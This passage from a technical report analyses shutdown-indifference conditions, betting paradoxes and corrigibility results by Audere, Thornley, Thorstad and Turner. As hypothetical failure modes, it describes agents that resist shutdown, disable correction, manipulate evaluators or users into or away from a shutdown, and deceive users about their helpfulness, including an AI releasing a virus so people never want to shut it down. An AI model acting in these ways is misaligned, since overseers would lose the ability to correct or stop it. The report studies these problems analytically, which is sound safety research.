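| Gives both cases equal weight, whatever their chances | NN and SS tie, above NS and SN | 0.1 | NS over NN, SN over SS |

The last two agents satisfy weak indifference, and each gives up 0.7 in expected utility. If Northland's victory has a fixed weight w, the agent prefers NS to NN only when w is below 0.45, and SN to SS only when w is above 0.55, so no fixed weight produces both preferences. To make both bets correctly, the agent would need to use the true probabilities, which are 0.1 when the courier goes north and 0.9 when he goes south, but this would give it a reason to change those probabilities.

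An agent with the 2015 term can make very bad bets on whether people will press its button. Audere imagines one that wants as many paperclips as possible to exist in a year's time. Its bet goes into a container that stays sealed for 364 days, so the bet can't influence whether people press the button. Even if a press is almost certain, the agent will accept a bet that creates one paperclip if nobody presses the button and destroys a million if somebody does.

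The size of the possible loss depends on the weights. An agent that gives the unpressed case a fixed weight w will risk up to w/(1 − w) units for each unit it could win. With equal weights it risks at most 1, with a weight of 0.95 it risks up to 19, and as w approaches 1 there is no limit. Equal weights can still be costly. If the chance of a press is 99%, an agent that stakes 0.9 to win 1 loses about 0.88 on average. (This bound is an added derivation.)

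Audere recommends looking for agents that violate one of the conditions in limited and predictable ways, rather than proposing schemes and being surprised when they fail. Thornley likewise treats his 2024 theorems as a guide to solutions. Fixed weights below 1 satisfy part of Audere's recommendation because they limit the odds the agent will accept. But a large weight on late shutdown, which encourages long-term investment, also loosens that limit.

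An agent that bets badly can also be useful. Armstrong and O'Rourke say one goal of indifference methods is "effective disbelief", where an agent acts as though some event could never happen. In the concert example, they make the robot disregard the 99% of cases in which no human checks a person's ID. The robot then gives wristbands and drinks only to people it believes are old enough. It would also bet at any odds that a human will check, but the venue's managers can tolerate that if nobody offers it such a bet.

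One commenter noticed that NS and SN tie at 0.8, and suggested that the agent choose between them at random. The war would then be an even contest, and the agent would still expect 0.8. Randomizing doesn't remove the cycle, because the conditions still imply the same four preferences between pairs of actions. But it does help the agent with equal weights. A coin toss between NS and SN averages 0.8 whichever side wins, so this agent values it at 0.8, compared with 0.5 for NN or SS.

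The difficulty comes after the toss. If the coin selects NS, the agent values it at only 0.4 and would rather switch to NN or SS. It therefore gets the 0.8 only if it can bind itself to the coin's result, just as a neutral agent gains from the arm only by building it before it knows how its luck will turn out. (These figures are also added.)

### Whether the conditions are desirable

Some commenters on Audere's proof would drop the condition on bets. One describes an AI whose task is to raise human intelligence with nanomedicine. It can run careful studies with people's cooperation, or release a virus that raises intelligence sooner and also makes people love the AI and never want to shut it down. If the shutdown button is equally unlikely to be pressed either way and the virus scores higher, the condition requires the AI to release the virus. The example is a good reason not to want an agent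 that competently pursues a flawed goal, but it is weaker as an objection to the proof, because Soares and colleagues already ask for such an agent in their fifth desideratum.

The commenter's alternative is close to causal indifference, with a fixed weight on each of the two imagined interventions. The commenter suspects that no utility function represents such an agent, but thinks this may be acceptable.

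Another suggestion is to have the agent care only about what happens while an "on switch" is on. If Northland's victory is the on position, the agent chooses NN and has no cycle. But it would also risk a million dollars to win one cent by betting that nobody will turn the switch off, as someone noted in reply. The person who made the suggestion wasn't much troubled by this, and didn't want an AI planning how to get good outcomes for itself after a shutdown. That is reasonable for the AI's own prospects, but the AI might be betting somebody else's money.

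Other commenters would give up indifference, because shutdown can be evidence that things are going badly and a corrigible agent should arguably want to shut down when its users want it to. The reply is that such an agent also has a reason to influence what its users want. It could keep them from wanting a shutdown by being helpful, or by deceiving them about how helpful it is.

Thorstad criticizes the reasoning behind weak indifference by comparing it to a flawed argument for not paying taxes. Either you will go to jail for nonpayment or you won't, and in both cases you would be better off with the money, so you shouldn't pay. This ignores that paying makes jail less likely. Thorstad says that a neutral agent reasons in the same way about how long it will run, and that programmers who make an agent neutral incur a "safety tax" in lost performance.

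Thorstad's example is a small grid in which a game lasts two steps, or five if the agent presses a button that delays shutdown. An ordinary agent presses the button to collect both coins. An agent trained for POST chooses at random between the two lengths, however many coins the longer game would bring. Thorstad concludes that the loss from choosing this way has no upper limit.

This is true of the number of coins but not of the proportion. If the short game yields one coin and the long game yields n, always delaying shutdown earns n, while a neutral agent that chooses each length half the time earns (n + 1)/2 on average. The difference grows without limit, but the neutral agent always earns more than half as much. (This calculation is this report's own.) The comparison with taxes is also limited, because a taxpayer cares about staying out of jail, whereas programmers deliberately build a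 neutral agent not to care how long it runs. Its reasoning is a mistake only if judged by a goal they chose not to give it. Even so, the loss is real, as it was for the agent that stole a dollar and ignored the risk of early shutdown.

### How the war would end under each choice

The proof divides the possibilities by who wins the war, which depends partly on where the courier goes. The following derivation, which is original to this report, divides them more finely, by who would win for each destination. Suppose a visit never helps the country visited. The probabilities in the example then determine three states. With probability 0.1, Northland wins wherever the courier goes, and with probability 0.1, Southland does. With the remaining probability of 0.8, whichever country he visits loses.

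| Action | Northland wins regardless (0.1) | The visited country loses (0.8) | Southland wins regardless (0.1) | Expected utility |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| NN | 1.0 | 0.0 | 0.0 | 0.1 |
| NS | −0.1 | 0.9 | 0.9 | 0.8 |
| SS | 0.0 | 0.0 | 1.0 | 0.1 |
| SN | 0.9 | 0.9 | −0.1 | 0.8 |

The agent's choice doesn't affect which of these states it is in. Weak indifference on this partition requires the agent to prefer one action to another if the first is better in all three states. SS is better than NS by 0.1 in the outer two columns but worse by 0.9 in the middle one, so the condition no longer requires the agent to prefer SS to NS. For the same reason, it no longer requires the agent to prefer NN to SN. The two preferences about bets remain, and they don't form a cycle.

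If a visit could sometimes help the visited country, there would be a fourth state. The middle state would still have a probability of at least 0.8, so both steps would still fail.

An ordinary expected-utility maximiser satisfies the finer condition, which only forbids choosing an action that is worse than another in every state. But it is no longer indifferent to the war. It sends the courier to one country and bets on the other because the courier's visit helps to decide the result. It would pay up to 0.8 for this arrangement if the fee for a heretical bet rose. The finer condition rules out paying for influence in states where the agent has none, but allows it elsewhere.

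A commenter applied the story to a shutdown button. Northland's victory stands for no shutdown, and sending the courier to Northland stands for behaving in a way that alarms the evaluators. Betting on Northland means building factories that would be costly to wind down, and betting on Southland means doing work that is easy to interrupt. In the middle state, alarming behaviour leads to shutdown and reassuring behaviour prevents it. The agent wants the evaluators' decision to match its investments, so it can either reassure them and build the factories or alarm them and keep its work easy to interrupt.

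Compensation could remove this motive by making Southland's victory worth as much as Northland's after each action. Each action would then be worth what it pays when Northland wins, so the agent would choose NN, as it does with the 2015 term. The finer partition restores consistent preferences but doesn't provide both indifference and sound betting.

### Coherent preferences about being corrected

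Alexander Turner found a related conflict in a small decision problem. An agent starts in state B, has ten steps, and can end in A, B or C. Its reward depends only on the final state. At the first step it can disable correction and then move freely. If it doesn't, people give it a new policy that takes it to a state they have chosen. Turner calls the agent weakly corrigible to that policy if at least one of its best plans leaves correction enabled, and strictly corrigible if all of them do.

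Suppose first that the reward depends only on the place. An agent that disables correction can still go wherever people would have sent it, so disabling correction never reduces the reward it can get, and strict corrigibility is impossible. The agent is weakly corrigible to a policy that leads to A only if no other place has a higher reward than A. To be weakly corrigible whichever place people choose, it must value all three equally, and then it has no goal to pursue.

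The reward could instead depend on whether people corrected the agent. If every place is worth 2 after a correction and 1 without one (figures added here), the agent is strictly corrigible to all three policies. But if people don't intend to correct the agent and it can manipulate them into doing so, it gains 1 by manipulating them. Setting the value of shutdown too high creates a similar problem.

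Turner explains the conflict using the axioms of von Neumann and Morgenstern, which state when preferences between lotteries amount to maximising expected utility. A reward for final states gives the agent a ranking that satisfies these axioms and stays the same whether people would correct the agent anyway or only if manipulated. Corrigibility requires the agent to accept correction in the first situation and not to seek it in the second, and no fixed ranking of these final states produces both behaviours.

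Turner proved the result only for this environment, with a reward that depends only on the final state and a correction that doesn't depend on what the agent does. A commenter objected that a reward for the whole course of events could distinguish an agent that people corrected from one that manipulated them. Another commenter proposed compensating the agent for the difference between the best achievable rewards before and after the correction, plus a low reward for disabling correction. The agent would then have no reason to disable correction or manipulate people. Turner replied that manipulation would still be among the agent's best plans, so the proposal would not meet the strict standard.

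Turner also considered penalizing the agent for changing how well it could achieve a range of goals, compared with doing nothing. Nayebi's caution term works on the same principle. The penalty depends on what would happen by default, so it can discourage the agent from blocking a correction in one environment and from provoking a correction in another. Turner did not regard it as a full solution.

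In May 2023 he added a note to the analysis, standing by its technical claims but calling it practically irrelevant to alignment. In his view, it treats reward as the agent's goal, whereas in practice reward mostly adjusts a network during training, and the resulting policies are not optimal for reward.
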